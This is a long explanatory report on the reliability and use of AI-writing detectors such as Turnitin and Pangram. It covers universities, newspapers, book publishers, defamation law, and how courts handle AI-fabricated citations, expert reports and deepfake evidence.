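The University of Waterloo in Canada stopped using Turnitin's AI detection in September 2025, and its *Discontinuing use of AI detection functionality in Turnitin* (2025) gives the reasons as unreliability, bias against students whose first language isn't English, and cost. Waterloo cited studies, some of them from 2023, and its own testing, in which Turnitin more than once rated human writing as 100% AI. The 2023 studies tested older detectors, but newer independent tests have mostly left out Turnitin, so they don't show how much it has improved. Waterloo's own test would be more useful to other universities if it had published how many human texts it checked.

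Curtin University in Western Australia disabled Turnitin's AI detection on January 1, 2026. Its *Update on Turnitin AI-Detection Tool* (2025) describes the change as a way of "fostering trust and clarity" while the university makes its assessments more secure, and does not give accuracy as the reason. Murdoch University then disabled its detection reports to match other universities in the state. The University of the Free State in South Africa ended detection in July 2026, and its deputy vice-chancellor, Anthea Rhoda, told Nova News that it would rely instead on academic judgment and transparent assessment.

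Davis gave several reasons when Washington State University dropped Turnitin's detector in February 2026. The university had scanned 148,547 pieces of work in one semester. Davis calculated that a 1% error rate would have meant about 1,485 were wrongly flagged. That is the most a 1% rate could produce, because the calculation treats all the work as human-written. Davis also objected that students don't see the report before their instructor does. Turnitin lets instructors share it, but only after the paper is submitted.

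Some universities left Turnitin over its contract terms, so their departures don't show how often its AI detector is wrong. Arcadia University's *Turnitin AI Writing Detection* (2026) records that the American university first decided to keep the detector, calling the score "a starting point, not a final verdict". It then let the contract lapse on its lawyers' advice, because new terms gave Turnitin a permanent license to use student papers in developing products, including AI. Times Higher Education's *Southampton dumps Turnitin over use of students’ work to train AI* (2026) reports a similar dispute in Britain, in which Turnitin denied the accusations.

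### The case for keeping detectors

Turnitin reported that 53.6% of the work submitted through its system by Australian universities and colleges between October 2025 and April 2026 used some AI. In 10% of submissions, more than 80% of the text was AI-written, according to InDaily's *More than half of university assignments use AI. How should unis respond?* (2026). These figures come from a company that sells AI detection, and CQUniversity's *More than 50% of Australian university assignments used AI* cautions that a score doesn't show whether a student broke a rule. If only half of that 10% broke the rules, an instructor grading 200 essays would still have ten mostly AI-written essays that did.

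Unpunished cheating harms students who follow the rules, particularly where they compete for grades, scholarships or places in graduate programs. It also harms the people who later depend on the graduate. If a chatbot did a nursing or paramedic student's work, the degree certifies skills the student may not have, and patients have no way to check.

Faculty at Washington State University objected to losing Turnitin's AI detector mid-semester. In the Faculty Senate's *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use*, they point out that the university already banned relying on a score alone. Some had used the detector's results as a reason to compare a submission with the student's earlier writing or to look for concrete evidence. They added that programs taught online or built around writing can't easily move to supervised exams.

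Their strongest argument is that instructors will go on suspecting essays after a university switches the detector off, and those who seldom use chatbots may be much less accurate than a good detector. Davis anticipated this and told staff that suspicion of AI use is not enough for a finding either. That protects honest students but leaves instructors with little to act on except invented sources, interviews and a redesigned assignment.

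In *Turnitin's AI writing detection tool*, the University of Melbourne keeps the detector but tells staff that a high score is not proof of misconduct. It asks them to consider whether the subject or the student's style tends to be formulaic, since that makes a false positive more likely. Staff may not always do this. UMSU found that tutors, student advocates and students describe a "more complicated story" than the university's policy.

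An approach like Melbourne's makes sense where instructors have time to follow up each flag. An instructor with 300 essays and no paid hours for interviews will be tempted to rely on the score alone, and their students may be safer at a university without a detector.

### What the EU's AI Act will change

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on systems it classes as high-risk, and Annex III lists four such uses in education. One is "monitoring and detecting prohibited behaviour of students during tests". This would probably cover a detector sold for checking exam answers, such as those in the Yang and Rignol cases. A detector for take-home essays is harder to classify, because an essay written over two weeks is not obviously a "test". Another listed use is evaluating learning outcomes, which could cover a detector whose score determines the grade.

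The Act exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a preparatory task before a person makes the assessment. A vendor that advises universities never to act on the score alone could argue that its detector only performs such a task. The exemption does not apply if the system profiles people. A vendor relying on the exemption must document its reasoning.

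If the rules apply, the vendor will have to state the detector's accuracy in its instructions, and the university will have to assign competent people to oversee it and tell students that it is used in decisions about them. The Act also lets people ask for an explanation of the role a high-risk system played in a decision that significantly affects them. A 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk duties for education to December 2, 2027.

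European students have some protection under data-protection law, which restricts significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". In a 2023 case about credit scoring, the EU's highest court held that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if the organization receiving it relies heavily on it. That ruling could weaken an instructor's claim to have made the decision personally when they looked at a detector's score and then gave a zero.

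## What protects a journalist or author accused in public?

A student accused of using AI usually gets a formal charge, a person who decides it and a right to appeal, but a published writer often gets none of these, because anyone can paste an article into a detector and post a screenshot of the result. In September 2026, within minutes of a post on X by David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, people had run it through the detector Pangram, which rated it entirely AI-generated. Sacks replied that such detectors were bogus, according to *Interpreting Pangram* (Ronacher, 2026). That summer, the newsletter platform Substack had announced a partnership that lets readers scan posts with Pangram.

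Readers and editors can act on a screenshot of an AI-detector result before anyone has checked it, and nobody has a duty to withdraw it if it's wrong.

### Jonathan Alpert's essay

On November 25, 2026, The New York Times published an opinion essay in which the psychotherapist Jonathan Alpert argued against cutting off relatives over politics. Readers posted screenshots in which Pangram attributed more than 70% of the text to AI. *Did the New York Times Just Accidentally Publish an AI-Generated Article?* (Dupré, 2026) reports that the news site Futurism also scanned the essay and got the same result.

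Futurism also ran Alpert's other work through Pangram. The detector attributed over 90% of the text to AI in several of his 2026 articles for other outlets, and all of the text in a handful. It rated articles from the 2010s, including a 2012 essay for the Times, as 100% human.

Alpert denies using AI to write any of them. He told Dupré that the essay had gone through several rounds of revision with Times editors, that his writing had changed over the years, and that some of the criticism was probably political. When she asked whether AI had generated or edited any of the published text, he answered, "I wrote the article myself." He added that he sometimes accepts automatic spelling and grammar suggestions. The Times did not respond to her request for comment.

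Futurism's repeat scan shows that the readers' screenshots were genuine, but it is not evidence of who wrote the essay. The 70% score is also weaker evidence than it looks. *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Pangram labels a text "AI" only when it attributes more than 80% of it to AI, so Alpert's essay fell into the mixed range. On the pre-ChatGPT admissions essays, Pangram wrongly flagged far more applicants when the researchers also counted "mixed" results.

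The articles that scored above 90% are stronger evidence. Several outlets published them, so one newspaper's editing can't easily explain them all. But they are not independent tests, because if Pangram misclassifies a style once, it may do so every time.

The older articles make it unlikely that Alpert has always written in a way that Pangram mistakes for AI. But Alpert's style may have changed recently, and Pangram may have trained on a 2012 Times essay. Articles from 2020 or 2021 would be a better comparison. Spelling suggestions probably don't explain the result, since proofreading triggered no flags in the small NeurIPS test.

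The denial adds little, since an honest writer and a dishonest one would both make it. Together, the scores make some AI wording more likely than not, but they can't show who or what introduced it, or whether the argument was Alpert's own. The Times is better placed to find out because it can compare the version he submitted with the published one.

### Writers who acknowledged using AI

Dupré's *New York Times Issues Stern Warning to Its Freelance Writers* describes two clearer cases the Times had faced that spring. In March, people publicly accused a contributor to "Modern Love", its personal essay column, of generating her piece with AI. She later told Futurism that she had used chatbots to conceptualize and edit it. In April, the paper cut ties with a freelancer who admitted using AI to produce a book review, which had copied heavily from a piece in The Guardian.

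The book review was the easier case, because anyone could compare the two articles and the copying was misconduct with or without AI. The people who accused the "Modern Love" writer were right that AI was involved, but the writer acknowledged less than they alleged.

A 100% score can have the same ambiguity. Pangram gave one to a Washington Post column by Santiago Schnell, the provost of Dartmouth College. He told Albergotti that the ideas were his own, that he had used ChatGPT to refine a few arguments and check the grammar, and that Post editors had then revised the column several times. ChatGPT may have changed more than he realized, or Pangram may have exaggerated ChatGPT's share. Ronacher writes that Pangram often labels text 100% AI when the writer used a language model as an assistant.

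### What newspapers promise the accused

In May 2026 the Times sent all its freelancers a reminder of its AI rules, which Pugliese reproduced in *NYT just sent a memo to all freelancers on use of A.I*. Freelancers may not submit anything that generative AI has "generated, modified or enhanced", or enter their material into such tools. The detailed policy also forbids using AI to clean up or rephrase their writing, though they may use it for high-level brainstorming.

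This rule bars freelancers from having a chatbot polish an essay, which removes one source of doubt. But the memo contains no procedure for deciding whether a freelancer has done so. Susan Wessling, the standards editor who signed it, doesn't promise to notify a freelancer of a complaint, share the detector's report, hold a hearing or allow an appeal. Freelancers with doubts must ask their editor before going ahead.

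Times staff have separate guidelines and approved AI tools. The paper's Canada bureau chief published an AI-generated summary of a politician's views as if it were a quotation. The Times corrected the article weeks later and said the reporter should have checked the tool's output.

The Wall Street Journal's opinion section takes nearly the opposite approach to outside contributors. In August it published a piece by the billionaire investor Stanley Druckenmiller attacking the Treasury Secretary's bond-market policy. Pangram rated the piece 100% AI, and Druckenmiller readily confirmed that he writes everything with AI, "for the same reason I use a calculator". Paul Gigot, who runs the section, responded in a column that *Much ado about artificial intelligence* (Roush, 2026) quotes. He said that his own staff must write their work themselves, but that outside contributors aren't professional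 writers and many already employ speechwriters. In his view, what matters is the argument that the contributor stands behind.

Under Gigot's rule, a contributor has little to fear from an AI-detector flag, whether or not it is correct. This protects a famous investor well, but Gigot also asks whether the author has the "standing and credibility" to make the argument, which a young freelancer may lack.

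The Washington Post has guest writers confirm that no "artificial intelligence or editing software" created or manipulated their submission, which, read literally, could cover a spelling checker. The Financial Times forbids AI in the writing process. In August, after readers asked about AI, it added a note to a guest column conceding that AI had been used to shorten the piece. *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that in Australia, Crikey took down a series of articles because the writer had used ChatGPT in editing, and The Sydney Morning Herald removed an academic's article after she admitted using AI.

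Neither the memo nor the Journal's and Post's public statements offer an accused writer notice, the detector's report, a hearing or an appeal. Editors can still investigate informally. Alexios Mantzarlis, who co-founded a publication about digital deception, suggested to the Reuters Institute, a journalism research center in Oxford, that an editor use several detectors, compare the reporter's older work with the disputed piece, discuss how the reporter writes and perhaps ask for the document's history. He thinks that even then it will usually be impossible to know for sure.

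Editors can avoid making public accusations about unpublished submissions. Neil Clarke, who edits the science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld*, doesn't screen manuscripts with detectors, but he thinks some could help if editors check the findings. He told NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026) that submissions "should end in rejection, not an accusation". Rejecting a submission without an accusation protects the writer's reputation, but a writer who never hears about a wrong flag can't dispute it.

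### Book deals

Publishers now put strict AI clauses in contracts and use Pangram to vet manuscripts, according to The Week's *Pangram* (2026). Their reasons are commercial as well as ethical. American copyright does not protect machine-generated material without enough human authorship, so a publisher could pay for a novel and be unable to stop others from copying parts of it.

Jerry Falade, a Nigerian doctoral student in Texas, reportedly sold two crime novels to Macmillan's Minotaur Books for $2.4 million after an auction with 14 bidders. The deal collapsed on July 29, 2026, when his agents withdrew the manuscript, according to SmarterArticles' *Guilty Until Proven Human* (2026). Agent Marc Gerald said the agency had vetted the book for AI use with Falade and could no longer substantiate what it had been told. The agency indicated parts of Falade's account had changed. Falade said the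 story, structure and voice were his, and pointed to time-stamped drafts, notes and dated WhatsApp messages.

The published facts don't establish that AI wrote any of the book. The agency and Falade could have examined the changed account together as evidence, but outsiders can't weigh it without knowing what changed.

Kathryn O'Connor Mertens lost her agent that November because of an AI-detector result. *Agent pulls debut Wild Horse Country after a Pangram flag* (2026), published by Entangled Text, which sells AI writing software, reports that a British publisher's scan had suggested her novel might be AI-generated. The deals being unwound reportedly include a two-book sale in Germany and offers in the Netherlands and Italy. She denies using AI and is taking legal advice.

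Kathleen Schmidt, who writes about publishing, reposted the letter that the agent, Sara O'Keefe, sent to colleagues. O'Keefe had learned of concerns about the book at nine that morning. She acknowledged that O'Connor Mertens had shown her eleven drafts and a notebook of character notes and plans, but wrote that a "significant question-mark" remained over the novel. Schmidt asks why Pangram flagged it if two other detectors had not.

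A series of drafts is the best evidence most novelists could offer that they wrote a book themselves, although drafts can be forged. Drafts also give an investigator far more to examine than the final text does. The investigator could trace how a scene changed or question the author about a discarded subplot, which would take longer than a morning.

The Canadian publisher Boréal relied on metadata, the hidden information stored with a file, when it dropped the prize-winning novelist Thelyson Orelien. An outside analysis had found AI-related markers there. According to Entangled Text's *Canadian publisher Boréal cuts ties with author* (2026), the publisher said it couldn't establish exactly how AI was used and might never know. Such markers can show that a file passed through an AI tool, but not whether the tool wrote a chapter or checked its spelling.

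| Writer | What raised suspicion | Writer's answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jonathan Alpert | Pangram scans by readers | Denies using AI | No comment from the Times |
| Times book reviewer | Copied passages | Admitted using AI | Times cut ties |
| Stanley Druckenmiller | Style and a Pangram score of 100% | Confirmed using AI | Journal stood by the article |
| Jerry Falade | Agency could not substantiate his account | Says the work is his, cites drafts and messages | Lost a reported $2.4 million deal |
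| Kathryn O'Connor Mertens | Publisher's Pangram scan | Denies using AI, has eleven drafts | Lost her agent; deals being unwound |

Penalties in these cases depended more on what the publisher or newspaper would tolerate than on how strong the evidence was. For example, Druckenmiller was penalized least even though his AI use is certain.

The Authors Guild, which represents American writers, wants publishers to disclose their methods and give authors a full opportunity to defend themselves. In *Can AI Detectors Be Trusted?* (2026), it argues that canceling a contract based only on accusations or detector results would be a material breach. Whether a court would agree depends on the contract, and an author who has only an offer has much less to enforce. The Guild invites falsely accused members to ask it for legal help.

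Some writers try to protect themselves in advance by buying a certificate of human authorship. ProudlyHuman, an Australian organization, asks authors to declare that they made no more than minimal use of generative AI, then runs several detectors on the text. A person reviews unclear cases, and authors can appeal a refusal, according to the Reuters Institute. If a text fails, the organization reports only that it could not confirm human authorship. This process is fairer than what most accused writers get, but it still relies on detectors, so a writer whose natural prose triggers them may not get a certificate.

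### The case for public checking

A byline tells readers whose work they are reading. Max Spero, Pangram's chief executive, asked in the Columbia Journalism Review's *Pangram dreams of a slop-free future* (2026) why he should read a newsletter that its author hadn't bothered to write. But in a Reuters Institute survey covering six countries, a third of respondents were comfortable with AI writing the text of an article. Even those readers may object to a newspaper that forbids AI writing and then publishes it without saying so.

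Outsiders have found AI use that editors missed or didn't disclose. Albergotti scanned a month of guest columns in the Times, the Journal and the Post, and Pangram labeled 10 of the 310 as AI and another 40 as partly AI. At the 0.01% error rate Pangram claims for human text, it would be unlikely to flag even one column wrongly. The admissions data suggest an error rate of roughly 1% to 3% per essay, counting mixed results. At those rates, only about four to eight of the 50 flags would be wrong. The Post did not comment on its 17 flagged columns.

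A publisher may also take no action until a case is public. Jane Friedman, who reports on the book industry, notes that the first evidence against Mia Ballard's novel *Shy Girl* came from readers' analysis. Hachette pulled the book only after a New York Times article.

Detectors have also improved enough to change some critics' minds. The science writer Tim Requarth had argued that they were suitable only for studying large collections of text. After consulting computer scientists, he conceded in a correction to *The Problem with AI Detector Companies* (2026) that Pangram is quite accurate on fully AI-generated text, even short passages.

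Complaints about false flags don't always hold up when checked either. Whitcomb describes an academic who said Pangram flagged her papers from 2016 and earlier. Other users traced the flagged text to an online abstract of about 200 words, which Whitcomb implies was more recent. He also scanned about 80,000 words of his own writing, mostly two unpublished novels from before ChatGPT, and Pangram flagged nothing. Pangram can't have trained on the novels, so the result is good evidence, though only for one writer's style.

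A count of confirmed cases favors the detector, because a writer who used AI can confirm a flag by admitting it, but one who didn't has no equally conclusive way to refute it.

### The case against it

Small error rates add up for people who publish often. If Pangram wrongly flags one in 10,000 human-written texts, a columnist who writes 1,000 articles without AI over a career has about a 10% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once. At the company's newer figure of one in 24,000, the chance is about 4%. Both calculations assume that errors are independent. Readers who scan thousands of articles usually post only the flagged ones, so their followers don't see how many were scanned.

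An accuser can also choose which passage to test. Someone accused the essayist Freddie deBoer of using AI because Pangram had rated a section of about 300 words from one of his essays as 100% AI with high confidence. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken* (2026), he reports that Pangram rated the whole essay, about 5,000 words, as 100% human with high confidence, and that it also rated smaller pieces of the section as human. These results can't all be right. Pangram scores text window by window, so its rating may depend on which sentences fall in the same window.

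James Taranto of The Wall Street Journal rescanned three of the paper's op-eds that the newspaper study by Russell and colleagues had identified as containing AI text. Requarth recounts that all three results differed from the study's database:

| Op-ed | Label in the database | Taranto's scan | Writer's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Mixed | 100% human | Checked grammar with ChatGPT, pasted nothing back |
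| Second | AI | 44% AI | Used no AI |
| Third | Mixed | 100% AI | Sometimes pasted in AI-edited text, has since stopped |

A software update between the two scans might explain the changes. The new results fit the first and second writers' accounts better, although 44% AI still contradicts the second writer's denial. The third writer's new result fits their account worse. Someone who had posted the database labels would have accused the first writer of more than the later scan supports.

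Screenshots can also leave out Pangram's own qualifications. DeBoer finds that many readers mistake the percentage for a degree of certainty, when it is a share of the text. The Reuters Institute's journalist submitted a short AI-written text, which Pangram rated 100% AI but with low confidence. After she edited it by hand, the label changed to "moderately AI assisted". Spero told NPR that mistakes are more likely in short texts. Pangram trains its model on human texts that AI has partly rewritten, so that it can recognize mixed authorship. But the error rates it advertises cover human text flagged as AI and AI text it missed. They don't measure how often it labels a human draft polished with AI as entirely AI-written.

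Pangram has not always acted as cautiously as it advises. Requarth points out that its 2024 technical report strongly discouraged using the classifier as the "sole arbiter" of academic integrity. In February 2026, Spero publicly taunted a Guardian journalist, writing that Pangram had classified nine of their articles from two weeks as fully AI-generated. He had compared 871 of the journalist's articles from six years, which is much better evidence than a single scan. But his company sells AI detection to worried publishers and authors, so he has a financial interest in such accusations.

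Other accusers may use much less accurate tools. The Authors Guild ran five detectors on ten of its articles from 2022 or earlier. Pangram attributed none of the text to AI, but Sidekicker.ai attributed 71% to 100% of each article to AI. ZeroGPT gave an obituary of the writer Joan Didion a score of 66%.

Fear of being flagged also changes how people write. Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter, told NPR that she now avoids certain words and leaves out some commas to make her prose look more human. She had lost a possible job after the client's detectors flagged her sample. The client said she chose another writer for experience and fit, and that the scan was not the deciding factor.

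### Defamation and freelance work

An accused writer can sue for defamation, but American law makes such cases hard to win. The writer generally has to prove that the accuser made a false statement of fact, and "Pangram rated this essay 70% AI" may be true even if a person wrote every word. "She used AI to write this" is a factual claim, but courts often protect it as opinion if the accuser shows the evidence for it and implies no undisclosed facts.

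Under *Philadelphia Newspapers v. Hepps* (1986), a person suing a media outlet over a matter of public concern must prove that the accusation is false. A writer accused of using AI would therefore have to prove that no AI was involved. If a court treats the writer as a public figure, the writer must also show that the accuser knew the claim was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. An accuser who relied on a reputable detector could probably rebut that.

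English law puts more of the burden on the accuser than American law does. The person accused must show that the statement caused, or is likely to cause, serious harm to their reputation. The accuser must then prove that the statement was true or establish another defense, such as honest opinion. A British novelist may therefore have a better chance of winning than an American one, though a lawsuit can still cost more than a debut author earns.

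Neither country's defamation law requires an editor to commission another article. Staff journalists with a union contract can often challenge a dismissal before an arbitrator, but a freelancer usually works from one assignment to the next. An editor who believes a screenshot can stop replying without accusing the freelancer of anything. McGraw told her client that she had written the sample herself, then let the matter drop because she considered the job minor.

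## How do courts treat AI-detector results against litigants and lawyers?

Judges generally ask a lawyer suspected of filing AI-written work for an explanation before they impose a penalty, whereas a freelance writer can lose work over a screenshot of a detector result without getting to respond.

Courts hear accusations that AI wrote a brief, a witness statement or an expert's report, and accusations that AI made or altered a photograph, video or recording offered as evidence. In both kinds of case, judges have mostly relied on things either side can check, such as a citation or a file's history, and detector scores have played little part so far.

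### Cases that do not exist

When a lawyer cites a ruling that a chatbot invented, the opposing lawyer or a judge's clerk can find out in minutes. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a worldwide tally of such cases. By April 2026 he had counted more than 1,200, about 800 of them in American courts, according to Michigan Public's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system*. A federal court ordered an Oregon lawyer to pay $109,700 in sanctions and costs, which may be the largest penalty.

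The tally includes cases with very different outcomes. *Judges are identifying suspected AI hallucinations in Pa. court cases* (Boden) reports that it lists 13 Pennsylvania cases from 2025 with confirmed or implied AI errors. In a couple of them, the judge only issued a warning. The tally also can't show how many filings AI wrote, because nobody has a reason to complain about a brief with correct citations.

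In federal civil cases, Rule 11 makes lawyers responsible for what they sign. A judge who finds a citation to an invented case normally issues an order to show cause, requiring the lawyer to explain why they should not be sanctioned. In *Tercero v. Sacramento Logistics* (Eastern District of California, 2025), the judge issued the order on June 16, the lawyer responded four days later, and the judge imposed a sanction on September 9.

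A judge can sanction a lawyer for fake citations or quotations without deciding whether the lawyer used AI. In *Hill v. Workday* (2025), a federal judge sanctioned a lawyer even though the record was "less than clear as to the source of the fake citation". It was clear that nobody had checked the cited law or tried to read it. In December 2025, a California appeals court ordered the lawyer Fahim Farivar to pay $7,500 for a brief with fabricated quotations and misstated cases. Opposing counsel had accused him of using AI, and Bloomberg Law's *LA Lawyer Sanctioned After Opposing Counsel Claims AI Misuse* (2025) reports that the justices held him responsible for the errors whether or not he had used it.

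In a patent suit against Overstock.com, Judge Julie Robinson ordered the lawyers to name the AI platform they had used and to say whether their client knew, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Slams Patent Lawyers for AI-Hallucinated Cites in Brief* (2025). She could fault the brief for its nonexistent quotations without their answer.

Colombia's Supreme Court fined a lawyer 15 times the monthly minimum wage for citing rulings whose numbers, dates and judges do not appear in any official register, according to El Cronista's *La Corte Suprema toma decisión histórica*. The ruling, *AC739-2026* (2026), reproduces the lawyer's list of authorities, which are labeled as "verifiable" in the court's own case-law office.

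A detector flag on a brief would usually not prove misconduct, because American lawyers may use AI if they check the result. Some courts require lawyers to label material they produced with AI, and there a detector score might help to catch someone who left off the label. Joe Patrice, a lawyer turned journalist, expects such labels to become useless as AI spreads through nearly all legal software. If every brief carried the label, a detector flag would give the court no new information.

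### Lawyers who deny using AI

In February 2026, Nebraska's Supreme Court questioned Greg Lake, an Omaha lawyer, about a brief that cited fictitious cases. Lake denied using AI and said he had mistakenly uploaded a working draft from a computer that later malfunctioned. The justices were not convinced and referred him for discipline.

They had reason to doubt Lake. A person working from memory may get a name or a page number wrong but seldom makes up a whole case, and a broken computer doesn't explain how fictitious cases got into the draft. But lying to a court is a more serious charge than careless citation, and it's harder to prove. A lawyer may have copied the cases from a colleague who used a chatbot. To punish the denial itself, a disciplinary body would have to establish what Lake did and knew, which the fictitious cases alone can't show.

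In December 2025, Pennsylvania judge Matthew Wolf interrupted an argument to go through the errors in a brief one by one, after asking other people to double-check his work. Thomas King, one of the lawyers, apologized in court and later told a radio station that AI had not drafted the brief. Boden notes that it was unclear whether his denial also covered the legal research.

Another lawyer swore under penalty of perjury that she had used AI in limited ways or not at all. In September 2026 a federal judge in California ordered her to explain how erroneous quotations got into three documents, according to Mealey's *Judge* (2026). An honest lawyer can answer that kind of question by producing the ruling she misquoted and the notes she worked from, but she would have much less to offer in response to a detector score of 98% on her brief.

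### Expert reports

AI use in an expert's report poses a different problem, because the court wants the expert's own judgment. In 2023 the judge in the bankruptcy of Celsius Network, a cryptocurrency lender, excluded a 172-page report that AI had written in 72 hours. Drug & Device Law Blog's *Who Is the Expert When Expert Witnesses Use AI* (2026) quotes the ruling, which relied on the expert's testimony. He said that a person would have needed more than 1,000 hours to write a comparable report, and that he had spent longer reading the AI's report than generating it.

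In other cases, citation errors exposed an expert's use of AI. In *Kohls v. Ellison*, a challenge to Minnesota's law against political deepfakes, a judge rejected a declaration by an expert on AI's capacity to mislead because three of its sources didn't exist, according to Esquire Solutions' *AI Expert's Report Deemed Unreliable Due to "Hallucinations" Within*. In a copyright suit against Anthropic, the company's expert had used its chatbot, Claude, only to format her citations, and one of them came out wrong. Greenberg Traurig's *Expert Testimony in the Age of Generative AI* (2025) reports that the judge struck the paragraph and counted the error against the credibility of the whole declaration, although the expert had linked the real article correctly elsewhere. According to Willkie's *How Unchecked AI Exposes Expert Opinions to Exclusion* (2025), Anthropic said that a manual check had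 missed the mistake.

In *Matter of Weber* (2024), a New York judge rejected an expert's valuation as unreliable and speculative, and criticized his use of Microsoft's chatbot Copilot to check the figures. The judge asked Copilot a similar question on three court computers and got three slightly different answers. He concluded that lawyers should disclose AI-generated evidence and that a court should test its reliability before admitting it.

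### Would a judge admit a detector score?

American courts use two main tests for scientific evidence. The older one comes from *Frye v. United States* (1923), in which a murder defendant wanted the jury to hear that he had passed an early lie-detector test. The court refused because the method had not gained general acceptance among scientists in the field. New York and several other states still follow *Frye*.

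When deciding whether to admit expert testimony, federal courts and most states follow *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993) or something close to it. The judge considers whether the method is testable, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it errs, whether standards control its use, and how widely experts accept it. Federal Rule 702 now requires the party offering an expert to show it is more likely than not that the testimony rests on enough data and on reliable methods, reliably applied to the case.

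The best text detectors could meet part of the *Daubert* test, because researchers have measured their error rates on essays, journal abstracts and news articles. Those rates would be hard to apply to a witness statement or an expert report, because lawyers often help to write these documents, many follow a template, and the main published tests didn't include them. The detectors would probably do worse under *Frye*, because specialists still disagree about whether a flag on one text can support an accusation.

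Few courts have ruled on AI-detector results. Judge Marber annulled Adelphi University's finding against Orion Newby without deciding whether any detector was reliable. Jason Ostendorf, a Maryland appellate lawyer, advises accused people to demand the method behind the accusation and challenge its admissibility, according to ABA Journal's *AI detection tools might not be the answer just yet*. In the same article, the lawyer Antony Haynes describes asking ChatGPT about seven excerpts he had written before the pandemic. It gave each at least a 30% chance of being AI-written, and one a 60% to 80% chance. His test is evidence against using a chatbot to detect AI writing, but not against purpose-built detectors, which work differently.

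### Proposed Rule 707

A party with a detector score may have no expert, only an assistant who pasted the text into a website. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal evidence rules, is concerned about this kind of evidence and gives the example of a witness who merely "pressed the button" on a facial recognition program and can't explain how it works.

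The committee's proposed Rule 707 would apply the standards of Rule 702 to AI output that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it, even when no expert presents it. The May 2026 draft adds that the party offering the output would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system produced it. In exceptional cases, a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests with a low error rate. The opposing party would have to get reasonable notice.

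The draft's explanatory note suggests factors for a judge to consider, and a text detector would satisfy some better than others. Independent researchers have evaluated several detectors, which counts in their favor. The note also recommends asking whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances like those of the case, and whether the other side can reproduce the output. In September 2026, Pangram retired the version that most of the outside studies had tested, so a person flagged by that version may be unable to rerun it. The draft's title limits it to evidence presented at trial, so it would probably not apply when one lawyer attaches a detector score to a request for sanctions against another.

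The committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the first version of the rule for comment, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. A year later it redrafted and postponed the rule. According to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026), the rule could not take effect for more than three years.

Supporters of proposed Federal Rule of Evidence (FRE) 707 include the American College of Trial Lawyers. Its *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows, Jr. on Proposed FRE 707* argues that AI output often serves as expert testimony and should meet the same standard. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties are already offering AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases.

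The Justice Department replied that Rule 702 already covers such evidence. The American Bar Association also calls the proposal redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). Trial lawyers objected that it could make routine evidence, such as surveillance footage, harder to admit. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) makes the opposite objection, that the rule would encourage parties to bring unreliable evidence. The redraft partly meets that concern by normally requiring an expert. The redundancy argument is weaker for detector scores, because the committee says that Rule 702 doesn't clearly apply when no expert testifies.

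### Recordings that may be fake

A party who offers a recording in federal court must first authenticate it. Rule 901(a) requires only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the recording is what the party says it is. Testimony from a witness who was there is normally enough, and the other side can still dispute the recording in front of the jury.

State courts apply similar rules. In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a landlord-tenant suit in Alameda County, California, the plaintiffs, Ariel and Maridol Mendones, had no lawyer. They submitted videos of supposed witnesses to support a motion to win without a trial. Judge Victoria Kolakowski noticed that in two videos of a woman named Geri Haas, the face lacked expression and the picture looped. Another exhibit of her looked real. EDRM reports that at a hearing in June 2025, Maridol Mendones said some of the witnesses had died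 or that she could not contact them.

In July Kolakowski ordered the plaintiffs to answer questions about the exhibits and submit sworn declarations. eDiscovery Today's *Deepfake Videos and Images Lead to Terminating Sanctions* (2025) quotes her point that Apple's built-in AI tools require iOS 18 and at least an iPhone 15 Pro, which did not match the information about the phone. Practice Source's *What happens when AI deepfakes fool a judge?* recounts that she dismissed the case with prejudice on September 9, so the plaintiffs can't bring it again. She upheld the dismissal in November, finding that the exhibits were AI-generated "or otherwise altered", according to Mealey's *Judge Terminates Case Of Pro Se Plaintiffs She Says Submitted AI-Altered Evidence* (2025).

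The visual clues were crude, and a better fake would not have had them. People do little better than chance at recognizing difficult AI images by eye. The phone details and the missing witnesses were stronger evidence, because the plaintiffs could have rebutted it by producing the original device or a living witness.

Parties also call genuine recordings fake. In a suit over a fatal Tesla crash, the plaintiffs wanted to question Elon Musk about recorded statements about the car's self-driving abilities. Tesla's lawyers argued in 2023 that Musk could not remember making them and that famous people are often targets of deepfakes. The judge called the argument deeply troubling because it would let any public figure avoid responsibility for recorded words, and tentatively ordered Musk to testify. In *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), a federal judge set aside a defense verdict after the defense lawyer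 told jurors, without basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured".

Fake evidence can also go unchallenged. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a case in which federal prosecutors in Texas indicted someone based on audiovisual material that an informant had fabricated. The prosecutors later dropped the case without giving a reason, and the fabrication became public when a court sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. Nobody has established that the informant used AI.

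### Proposed Rule 901(c)

The committee has also drafted a rule for deepfake disputes, which it is holding in reserve. To start an inquiry, a party who claims a recording is fake would have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that someone fabricated it with generative AI. The party offering the recording would then have to persuade the judge that it is more likely than not authentic.

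| Rule | Who must show what | How convincingly |
|---|---|---|
| 901(a), in force | The party offering an item: that it is what they say | Enough for a reasonable jury to agree |
| Draft 901(c), first step | The challenger: that generative AI fabricated it | Enough for a reasonable jury to agree |
| Draft 901(c), second step | The party offering it: that it is authentic | More likely than not, to the judge |
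| 702, in force | The party offering an expert: that the method is reliable | More likely than not, to the judge |
| Draft 707 | The party offering AI output without an expert: that it is reliable | More likely than not, to the judge |

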